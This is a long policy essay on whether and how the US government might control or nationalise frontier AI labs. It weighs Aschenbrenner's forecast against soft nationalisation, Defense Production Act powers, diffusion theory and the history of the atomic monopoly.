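A chatbot can give bad medical advice or reproduce an author's book. Governments deal with harms like these through lawsuits, fines and disclosure rules, as they do with cars and medicines. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) points out that a new European directive makes producers of software, including AI systems, liable for harm without proof of fault. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the most severe risks from frontier models. Even under those laws, the company decides what to build and when to release it, while the state sets conditions and punishes breaches. This approach assumes that, after a breach, there will still be someone to pay and a court to make them pay.

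That assumption fails for a technology that might decide a war, because a defeated country can't sue for damages. Governments also have to worry about who else has such a technology, which product law doesn't cover. A superintelligence would be more dangerous to Americans if the Chinese army stole it, whereas a car with bad brakes is no more dangerous to them if the Chinese army owns the same model. So the national security state regulates possession and secrecy as well as safety, by vetting the people involved, restricting what they publish and deciding who may buy.

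The state controls military technology to different degrees. Private companies make components for American nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one. Boeing builds stealth fighters for profit but may sell them only to the government, while it sells airliners freely. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses both examples, and much of the disagreement is about whether the state will control frontier AI more like warheads or more like fighters. AI fits neither category well because the weapon and the consumer product are largely the same. Anthropic's Fable 5 is the public version of its Mythos 5 model, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, so restrictions meant for a cyberweapon can also affect people who use the model to write emails.

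### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a startup develop superintelligence, and compares this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

Aschenbrenner expects the state to step in suddenly because of what he saw in early 2020. In late February he could see Covid spreading exponentially, while New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Aschenbrenner bought masks and bet against the stock market. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than a tenth of GDP. He concludes that Washington ignores exponential growth until its effects are very close, and then responds crudely but on an enormous scale.

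The pandemic is better evidence of how quickly the government might respond to AI than of what form its response would take. Washington responded to the pandemic mostly with money and emergency orders. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to redirect vaccines and test kits, but left their manufacturers in private hands.

His other comparison is with the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard saw that a bomb was possible long before most of his colleagues, who mocked his appeals for secrecy. In 1939 he drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt. The government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which did little. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 for his research, about $135,000 in today's money. When a British government report concluded in 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, the American committee ignored it for months, and the full-scale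 effort began only that December. In Aschenbrenner's account, results eventually convinced most scientists that a bomb was near, and the government followed them.

December 1941 was also the month of Pearl Harbor. It is hard to know how much the Manhattan Project owed to scientific consensus and how much to the war, and the forecast depends on the answer. Aschenbrenner accepts that the United States may be at peace when a consensus on AI forms, and he expects a formidable Chinese AGI effort to create the urgency, but a rival's research programme might not do that as reliably as an attack.

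He expects the political mood to shift after either a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading laboratories, after which every senator would have a strong opinion. Around 2026 or 2027, officials would start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. Claude Mythos Preview came close to being a frightening demonstration of this kind in April 2026. The main federal response so far has been a voluntary testing scheme, which is much less than he predicts, though his deadline is still two years away.

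The Project need not literally be nationalisation. Aschenbrenner imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the cloud providers, the AI labs and the government. The labs would "voluntarily" agree to merge (the ironic quotation marks are his). A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power. Military uses would stay with the government, but private companies would develop civilian ones after the first dangerous period, much as Boeing used what it learned from building bombers to develop the 707 airliner.

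### Five reasons for a government project

All of this is a forecast, and events can prove it wrong. Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a forecast too. But in much of the chapter he argues that the government should take charge, and that recommendation could be sound even if Washington never acts on it.

He starts with defence. He expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so the armed forces would have to replace it within years. They would begin with countermeasures against superhuman hackers, engineered pathogens and drone swarms capable of a first strike on American nuclear forces. This work requires the lab and the military to cooperate very closely. It doesn't obviously require a merger, since Boeing was a private company when it made the B-29 bomber, which cost more than the Manhattan Project.

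Aschenbrenner also wants "a sane chain of command". A chief executive with sole control of a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and wouldn't need the staff's cooperation once AI had replaced most of them. Courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military. The special governance structures of AI labs, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably meaning the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. This is his strongest reason, because a purchase contract doesn't settle who commands the system, but it assumes that the government's own restraints would survive the arrival of superintelligence.

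He doubts that any private company could withstand the full force of Chinese espionage. Protecting the model weights would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection of the data centres. He thinks security alone makes a government project necessary. It certainly requires the intelligence agencies, but defence contractors already work under clearances and secrecy without belonging to the state.

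The safety argument depends on how fast AI develops. Aschenbrenner says regulation might be appropriate if AI developed slowly. In an intelligence explosion, somebody would have to decide within days whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests look ambiguous, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights. Competing startups would be tempted to keep racing. He admits that he isn't confident a government project would handle this competently, so his case holds only if the alternative is worse.

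His last reason concerns other countries. He wants the democracies to pool their efforts, as Churchill and Roosevelt did in the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact to develop nuclear weapons together and not to use them without each other's consent. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain. The United States would also have to enforce a ban on rogue superintelligence projects elsewhere. A company can't enforce such a ban, but a government could do so without running the lab.

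Together, these reasons make a good case for close state involvement but a weaker one for a single merged project. Merging would mainly help by ending the race between American labs. Aschenbrenner's recommendation also rests partly on his forecast. He argues that if a government project is inevitable, an early one is better, because officials need a couple of years to secure the labs and organise the merger. Someone who doubts that it is inevitable has less reason to want it early. The rest of his advice doesn't depend on the timing. Congress and even the vice president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, so he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials this time.

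### Soft nationalization

*Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, offers the main rival forecast. Like Aschenbrenner, it predicts that national security concerns will draw the government in, but it expects control to grow step by step, where he expects a sudden shift. It also considers a merged government lab unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons.

Frontier AI had already attracted more than $1 trillion in private funding and employed tens of thousands of people when they wrote. Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had integrated their AI labs with the rest of their business, so taking the labs would damage the companies and start a huge legal fight. American policymakers have also believed since the 1980s that private competition produces innovation faster than state management. Many would expect a merger to make the country lose the lead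 that the merger was meant to protect.

Most importantly, the government may not need to own frontier AI. One of the essay's authors, replying to a comment, distinguishes ownership from control and argues that Washington probably wants only certain kinds of control, such as a say over cyberattacks, weapons and what reaches China. It could get these while leaving commercial uses largely alone. The essay lists thirteen sets of levers for doing so. Officials might station permanent inspectors inside labs, as they do at nuclear power plants, require approval for large training runs, check the identity of customers, restrict researchers' travel, or take seats on company boards.

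In one of the paper's scenarios, set in 2029, intelligence that China has built autonomous drone swarms leads Washington to demand security clearances for key researchers and board seats at the main labs. In another, set in 2035, a biotech startup's AI can design viruses that target particular ethnic groups, and the government buys the startup outright and bans similar private research. So even this forecast includes full nationalisation, though only of a small company whose product the government finds intolerable.

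*Soft Nationalization* makes a forecast that is hard to get wrong, because it covers everything from a contract to a buyout. Most American industries live with inspections and reporting rules, and nobody says that the state has softly nationalised them. The forecast is also closer to Aschenbrenner's than the essay suggests, since he expects contracts and a joint venture more than seizure. The clearest test between the two is whether the labs merge. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are still competing in 2029, under clearances and inspectors, *Soft Nationalization* will have been right about the form of state involvement.

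The Cairo Review's more recent version predicts a specific order of events. The state first demands visibility, through reports and evaluations. It then makes permission conditional, with a say over risky releases and over who gets access. After that it brings the labs into its own operations, through classified versions of models and priority access to chips and power. Outright nationalisation would come only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. The process could speed up if a model crossed a recognised danger threshold, officials learned too late about a major training run, the military came to depend on frontier models, or China made a breakthrough. According to the article, Washington was not close to formal nationalisation in mid-2026, but soft nationalisation was "already underway".

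### From customer to owner

Procurement is the weakest form of involvement. A government can decide what it will pay for and on what terms without passing a new law. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, directed that all Pentagon AI contracts adopt "any lawful use" language, which would leave the choice of uses to the military. A company can refuse, but it can be penalised for doing so. Lawfare reported that Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it kept its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

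Testing lets officials find out what a model can do before its public release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day route for early access but did not require a licence. The government can compel companies to disclose some information. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers to make companies report on training and safety tests, although the maximum fine for withholding such information is only $10,000. Forbidding a release is a much bigger step, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a comprehensive licensing regime would probably need substantial new legislation. Companies may also fight disclosure in court. Elon Musk's xAI argued that a Californian disclosure law took its trade secrets without compensation. A federal judge declined to block the law in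 March 2026, and the company's appeal is pending, according to Lawfare.

Security rules can govern a company's internal operations, including who works on a model, where the weights are kept and what employees may tell outsiders. Washington can write such rules into defence contracts, as it already does for cybersecurity, and can require clearances for classified work. It has less power over a lab that takes no government work, and OpenAI has asked Congress for a federal law that would make protection of model weights compulsory. Officials can also use immigration policy to influence labs, because a meaningful share of frontier researchers are in the United States on visas.

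Equity stakes give the government a share of the profits and sometimes a vote or a veto. In August 2025 the Trump administration took 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. It has also taken a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which reportedly gives it a permanent say over decisions such as moving jobs or cutting planned investment. According to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, almost no statute expressly allows such deals, but several are worded broadly enough to permit them, and a company that has agreed to sell is unlikely to sue. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent. Kalash thinks a stake like that could protect AI companies politically, because a state that owns part of a company may be slower to investigate it. He would put any shares in a separate public fund without voting power.

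The next form is compulsion, mainly through Title I of the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates two powers in it. The first lets the president put government orders ahead of everyone else's. Applied to an AI company, it would give the Pentagon the same model as other customers, only sooner, and its legality is well established. The second lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how far it goes.

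Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026, and Rozenshtein uses the dispute to explore how far the Act might reach. If the government demanded Claude without the contractual limits on its use, it could argue that the weights are the same and only the terms of sale have changed. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service and that it sells an unrestricted Claude to nobody. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's sweeping language gives the government a slight advantage in this case. A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the model's own refusals would look much more like an order for a new product, and the Act doesn't clearly say that a company must make something it doesn't already supply. The regulations let companies reject such orders unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Forced retraining might also breach the First Amendment if courts regard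 training as a form of expression.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. One judge refused to order Apple to do so. The FBI relied on a much weaker statute, so Apple's experience is only partly encouraging for an AI company. Because defying an order is a crime, a lab would probably comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency stay. Rozenshtein adds that officials needn't win in court if the threat changes the company's behaviour.

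The Act does not let a president seize a lab. Its original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills by executive order. The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use.

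The remaining powers are also temporary, and most were due to expire on 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). On 2 September Trump signed a stopgap law that extended a broad range of federal programmes (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026), and the draft published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) listed the Act among the extensions to 11 December. The administration was still invoking the Act in October to raise fuel output (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, so a long lapse is unlikely. But a bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 would stop the government from using the Act to build up a stake of 15 per cent or more in a company. It would also allow Title I orders only in a declared emergency, though this limit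 is weak because the president declares national emergencies.

A joint consortium would combine the labs' work under a common plan. It may involve less force than a compulsory order, but it would give the state more control, because officials would help direct the research. The Defense Production Act could provide a legal basis, since it allows "voluntary agreements" between the government and companies. Trump used this provision for munitions makers in June 2026, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* explains that such agreements let competitors cooperate in ways that might otherwise count as anti-competitive. The munitions agreement took nine months to arrange. The section that authorises these agreements never expires, according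 to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). If The Project ever starts, it may well start with such an agreement. The agreements don't supply money, though, so the organisers would need funding from Congress or investors to build a trillion-dollar cluster.

Ownership would let the government appoint the managers and decide what the lab builds. American governments have owned companies before, usually in a crisis and for a limited time. By the mid-1930s a federal corporation held stakes in about half the nation's banks, and in 2009 the Treasury took over much of General Motors. Those firms needed rescuing, and Congress had authorised the programmes. For a healthy AI lab, the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 would probably require a specific law, and the owners would be entitled to a fair price. Schneier and Sanders, in *If the Markets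 Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, put the whole federal research and development portfolio at $200 billion a year, while the two companies were being discussed as listing their shares at trillion-dollar valuations. Buying one at that price would cost as much as five years of federal research and development.

### How far the Manhattan Project comparison holds

Fermi needed the government's $6,000 because nobody else had much reason to pay for uranium experiments, and the government was the only customer for the finished bomb. The leading AI labs have private capital and customers all over the world, so Washington can't steer them just by funding them. It can still offer things they lack, including electricity, permits and protection from spies.

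*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that labs' revenue also helps improve their models. People choose products built on the best models, and their use provides data for training the next ones. Revenue supports a lab's valuation, which lets it raise money for more compute. A public fight with the government could reverse this process. Investors would become nervous while the lab still owed tens of billions of dollars for computing, and customers would drift away as its products fell behind. Washington might then have to rescue the company it had been trying to discipline, and could end up in control of a lab that was no longer at the frontier.

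Lab staff can quit. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, and many core researchers are already rich enough not to need the job. jhallard offers a thought experiment in which the government forces a lab to remove the refusals from its model. The lab takes twice as long as normal to deliver the new version. Over the next month three or four essential people leave, and reorganising to cover for them slows every other team.

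A government could seize the weights and the data centres, but much of what makes a lab good is knowledge its people have never written down. Meta hired star researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, yet as of early 2026 it had not caught up with the top American labs. The seized model would also fall behind the best ones, within a quarter by jhallard's estimate, whereas a nuclear warhead still works years after it leaves the factory.

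The obstacles he describes apply mostly to coercion. Aschenbrenner expects the labs to join more or less willingly, and tells researchers that it will be their duty to serve. Scientists went to Los Alamos willingly in wartime, but it is unclear whether today's researchers would do the same in peacetime, for a government many of them may distrust.

The Chinese government's behaviour is some evidence for jhallard's view. Beijing has far more power over private companies than Washington does, yet according to The Cairo Review it prefers to steer its AI labs through computing infrastructure, procurement and standards. A takeover could drive away engineers and slow research, and Chinese policy documents are full of concern about attracting talent. If a one-party state thinks seizing the labs would ruin their value, an American president has even more reason to think so.

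But the obstacles may not last. As jhallard acknowledges, every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people breaks under pressure, while one that depends on 15 executives and a large number of automated researchers resembles a defence contractor, which the government knows how to manage. Washington might only have to wait, and the Manhattan Project comparison would become more accurate over time, since the automation that would make AI militarily decisive would also make the labs easier to take over. This is the best defence of Aschenbrenner's forecast against its critics, and it means that the labs' independence today is weak evidence that they will still be independent in 2028.

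Talking as if state control were inevitable can also bring it about. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in selling chips, rejects the nuclear analogy, arguing that people use the same processors for video games and medical imaging. The Cairo Review makes a similar point with less self-interest. It argues that the more the heads of AI labs describe their products as decisive and close to weapons, the stronger they make the case for taking release decisions away from them, and the more Beijing will see the labs as arms of the American state.

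### Private labs under public rules

OpenAI wants the labs to stay private but be regulated by law. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), it accepts that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules. It wants Congress to turn the state laws on frontier AI into a national framework, with yearly independent audits, compulsory reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release.

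CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, so the main sanction for releasing a model that did badly would be public exposure and any resulting liability. OpenAI would benefit because it would keep the final decision and avoid differing state rules on the same risks. Still, the proposal would give officials a view of each model that current law doesn't guarantee them, without the disruption jhallard fears.

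OpenAI's proposal is better suited to the danger of a bad product than to the one that worries Aschenbrenner, in which a company's AI improves itself behind closed doors before release. The proposal does address this in part, by having outside assessors periodically examine models in internal use and measure progress towards self-improvement. But the assessors would struggle to keep up if the models were changing every week, and the paper doesn't say who could order a halt. It suggests that CAISI inform policymakers about the pace of AI, and leaves it to a future Congress to grant powers. That order makes sense if AI develops gradually. In an intelligence explosion, Congress would be too slow, and the decision whether to halt would fall to the company or to the president, using whatever emergency powers were available.

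### Public ownership for other reasons

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders support public ownership but do not believe in superintelligence. In their August 2026 essay they call the goal of replacing humans with artificial general intelligence "fanciful" and base their case on the companies' finances. Frontier models are very expensive to train and lose their value within months, competitors give away similar ones, and investors may conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic will never earn enough. If that happens, they say, the United States should take the companies over instead of letting them collapse. It could run their research as national laboratories and their data centres as regulated utilities, like water or electricity. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs.

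They think the public would get models that were open to inspection, trained on properly licensed data and free of advertisers' influence, whereas Aschenbrenner's government lab would be secret. The two proposals have little in common beyond the word "nationalise". The plan for public models is also conditional on a market collapse, which has not happened.

Schneier and Sanders's plan does avoid some of the difficulties of a wartime takeover. A failing company is cheap, its owners have less reason to fight, and its staff have fewer rival companies to join. The plan would cut pay to civil-service levels and let those who objected leave. That would be reckless for a country trying to stay months ahead of China, but it is tolerable if AI is a useful public service. The legal and practical obstacles to ownership are therefore greater when everyone believes frontier AI will decide the century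 than when investors have decided it isn't worth much.

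## The case that the best models do not decide who leads the world

Schneier and Sanders doubt that AI is worth what investors are paying for it. Other critics expect AI to matter as much as electricity did but doubt that the country with the best model will lead the world. In their view, a country becomes powerful by using a technology across its factories, offices and armed forces, which takes decades and which several countries can do at once.

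### Who gained from earlier industrial revolutions

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses history to argue against leading-sector theory, which explains a great power's rise by its dominance of a few new, fast-growing industries. According to that theory, the country that innovates first sells to everyone else at monopoly prices until rivals catch up, and converts the profits into power. People who expect the country with the best AI laboratory to lead the world this century reason in much the same way.

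Ding's own theory is about general-purpose technologies, which almost any industry can use but which require many other inventions and changes in working habits. Their effect on growth comes late and from many industries at once. Wellisz (2024), reviewing the book in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, puts this point at the centre of Ding's case. Being first brings little lasting advantage, because the knowledge spreads abroad long before the largest gains arrive. The country that adapts the technology most widely pulls ahead. Ding finds that a country's success in doing so depends on how many ordinary engineers it trains and how closely its universities work with its firms.

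Ding tests the two theories on three episodes. One is Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840, usually credited to cotton, iron and the steam engine. He argues that steam power spread too slowly to explain Britain's lead in that period, and gives more weight to iron machinery, which came into use in many trades. France had better elite schools of science, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair machines.

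By 1914 the United States had overtaken Britain, and Germany was the other challenger. German firms dominated chemicals, the most scientific industry of the day, and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Americans excelled at machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from firearms to sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and their colleges trained many mechanical engineers. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the industries usually credited with America's rise.

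In the 1980s, Japanese companies beat American ones in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy. Ding argues that it fell short because American firms of all kinds took up computers faster, helped by universities that produced far more software engineers.

Three episodes are a small sample, and the winner was rarely a backward country that only copied well. Britain invented much of the machinery it spread, and Americans did most of the early work on computers. The episodes are therefore strong evidence that a country can lead in the newest industries and still lose, but weaker evidence that being at the frontier hardly matters.

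The cases also come from periods when inventors could not keep their inventions to themselves. Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned how the new cotton-spinning machines worked, left for America anyway in 1789 and set up a mill in Rhode Island. An AI company can withhold its product more easily, because it sells access over the internet and can cut off a customer in a day. Ding's history is a good guide unless the leading model is far better than any other and its owner refuses to share it.

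Ding applies the theory to AI in *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), a paper for the think tank RAND. He says that Washington is training for a sprint towards artificial general intelligence when it should be preparing for a "diffusion marathon". In an interview with the South China Morning Post, reprinted in part in *China vs. USA* (2026), he said that what counts is whether a country can spread breakthroughs from its best laboratories to small businesses in places like Iowa or the inland province of Qinghai. Electrification raised American productivity only about four decades after the first dynamo, partly because it depended on later inventions such as the steam turbine.

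Someone could accept Ding's whole theory and still expect the United States to lead this century, though the contest would depend more on technical colleges than on training runs. His earlier article, *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), argues that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and that people who judge the country by its patents and top universities overrate it.

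### Why adoption might stay slow

Past delays prove little unless their causes still exist. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor try to show that these causes do. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, because they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that its effects will unfold over decades.

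"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process by which AI changes the economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, companies turn it into products, people and firms start using them, and then they reorganise their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models directly speed up only the beginning.

Medicine shows why the later stages can take so long. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had spotted the problem first. Mistakes like this show up only in real hospitals, and where mistakes kill people, users have good reason to adopt new tools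 slowly.

Reorganisation takes longer still. Early electric factories often replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory floor and retrained the staff.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered their critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They also thought it was a mistake for readers to warm to their original essay because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, as many did. Their forecast does not assume that AI will stop improving, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough in mathematics or on a benchmark is evidence for or against it. This is fair, but it means that only evidence from the economy can test their view, and by their own account that evidence will take decades to arrive.

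The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought that AI's risks called for extraordinary government action. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they admit that slow adoption doesn't hold back attackers, who can do harm without reorganising anything. They expect defenders to manage by fixing software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and preparing hospitals and power grids.

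The admission matters for the argument about great powers because a state that finds a way into a rival's power stations can use it that week, without retraining a workforce. Slow diffusion is a strong reason to doubt that a better model will quickly make a country richer, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would help in a cyberattack, where the defence depends on how fast the victims can repair their systems.

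### Factories, minerals and trained units

For weapons that fly or explode, the delays are physical. Bauschard notes that before a model can control a useful drone, someone must design the aircraft, find the minerals, make the components, supply the energy, train engineers, organise military units and move everything to the war. A better model helps with the design and the software, but it doesn't mine the minerals.

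Amdahl's law, a formula from parallel computing, describes this kind of limit. If a share *s* of a job speeds up by a factor *k* and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*). Suppose a new weapon takes ten years, with three spent on research and design and seven on testing, building factories and training crews. An AI that does the research and design a hundred times faster cuts the ten years to a little over seven. Making that work a million times faster would save only about another eleven days. On these made-up but not absurd numbers, the country with the much better model finishes about three years sooner, provided that its factories are as good as its rival's.

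The best models may not decide which country leads the world. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, whereas Alibaba planned a little over $53 billion across three years. But Chan thinks Beijing is competing in other areas. It wants to use AI in manufacturing, health care and government services, and it is particularly keen on robots. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. America has excellent robot software, but Chan doubts that its firms can scale up production as Chinese ones can. China also makes most of the world's small commercial drones, along with many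 of the motors, magnets and batteries inside them.

China also added over 540 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity in 2025, and Chan calculates that in four years it has built as much new capacity as the whole American grid. This comparison somewhat overstates China's gains, because about 80 per cent of the 2025 additions were solar and wind, which produce only a fraction of their rated output over a year. Even so, the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* counts this construction among the foundations for deploying AI at scale, and the heads of American AI companies keep warning of power shortages.

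So one country can lead in models and another in deployment. Whether China leads in deployment overall is less clear. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a November 2025 Microsoft estimate that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans used AI, against 15.4 per cent of working-age Chinese. That makes roughly 58 million Americans and 150 million Chinese, so the United States was ahead by share and China by total. The estimate also counts a person who asks a chatbot for recipes the same as an engineer who uses one to run a production line.

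Chinese officials seem to be acting as if diffusion is what matters. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online strategy journal, finds little public evidence that the Chinese state sees an American AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat that demands extreme measures. Beijing may have judged correctly, or it may be as slow to see the danger as Aschenbrenner thinks Washington was.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

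The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with the weapon until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Many people expected the bomb to settle world politics, and the American monopoly on it lasted longer than most estimates of any lead in AI.

The United States gained less from the atomic bomb than its officials had hoped. The bombs helped to end the war with Japan, though historians still argue over how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. In September 1945 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, went to a foreign ministers' conference in London expecting the bomb to make the Soviet Union more accommodating. Gregg Herken recounts in *The Winning Weapon* (1980) that the Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket. The conference ended without agreement. In 1946 the United States offered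 to hand its atomic weapons to an international authority once inspections were in place, and the Soviet Union refused.

While only the United States had the atomic bomb, communists took full control of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. In June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, to Britain, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal kept the city going until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. By then Mao's armies were taking China's major cities. The Soviet withdrawal from northern Iran in 1946 looks more like a success for the atomic monopoly. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no trace of one.

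Part of the explanation is a shortage of bombs. David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) puts the American stockpile at nine weapons in July 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in July 1948, none of them assembled. Assembling one took 39 men more than two days, and the air force had about 30 bombers able to carry them, all based in New Mexico. The stockpile reached the hundreds only around the time the monopoly ended.

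Even a large atomic attack might not have defeated the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the air force's plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought the Red Army could still advance quickly into Western Europe. Stalin, who had millions of soldiers within reach of American allies, told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He was partly bluffing, since he was also devoting vast resources to building his own.

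There was also a political reason. Truman thought of the bomb as a weapon for killing women and children and was very reluctant to use it again. George Quester, in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), asks why the United States did not threaten to attack unless Moscow gave up its own programme, an idea that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell considered at the time. Nobody knows whether such a threat would have worked. The American record therefore shows what a hesitant democracy gained from a monopoly. A dictator with the same bombs might have tried for more, which gives some support to people who worry about who holds the lead.

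David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the American atomic monopoly made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because Stalin feared looking weak. The monopoly also gave Western Europe some protection while its economies recovered. The United States went on to lead much of the world, but it did so with about half of global manufacturing, loans and grants that other countries badly needed, and alliances they wanted to join. This fits Ding's account of power much better than Bessent's.

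Sam Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute in Australia, accepts that it would have mattered enormously if Nazi Germany had built the atomic bomb first, but doubts that coming second, third or fourth made as much difference in the Cold War. Roggeveen thinks the importance of being first in AI depends on whether it becomes a weapon that eclipses nuclear ones, and on whether the rivals are fighting for survival or competing for advantage over the long term.

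A monopoly on AI might be more useful than the American nuclear monopoly was in 1948. A company that has trained a model can run as many copies as it has chips for, whereas the United States took three years to build its first fifty bombs. AI can also help design its successors, which a bomb cannot do. But a monopoly on AI would probably also leak faster, because a thief who steals a model's weights gets the finished product. Soviet spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the bomb, which the Soviet Union still had to build. Even so, their help was part of the reason it had a bomb in 1949, four years before the date American intelligence had thought most likely.

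### Whether AI could find the submarines

Today's rivals have nuclear weapons, so a country with an AI lead would have to overcome a threat of nuclear retaliation that the United States never faced during its nuclear monopoly. China and Russia protect their ability to retaliate mainly by hiding some of their missiles on submarines and road-mobile launchers. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find these forces, and strategists were debating whether new technology could do so well before language models existed.

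Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), argue that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo, and by 2017 the figure was about 80 per cent. Because silos no longer offer much safety, nuclear forces have to rely on concealment, but Lieber and Press think better satellites, drones and data processing are making them easier to find too. Austin Long and Brendan Green describe a precedent in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), showing that the United States tracked Soviet submarines during the Cold War much better than outsiders realised. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START arms treaty for the United States, warned in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that abundant sensors combined with fast analysis could expose mobile missiles.

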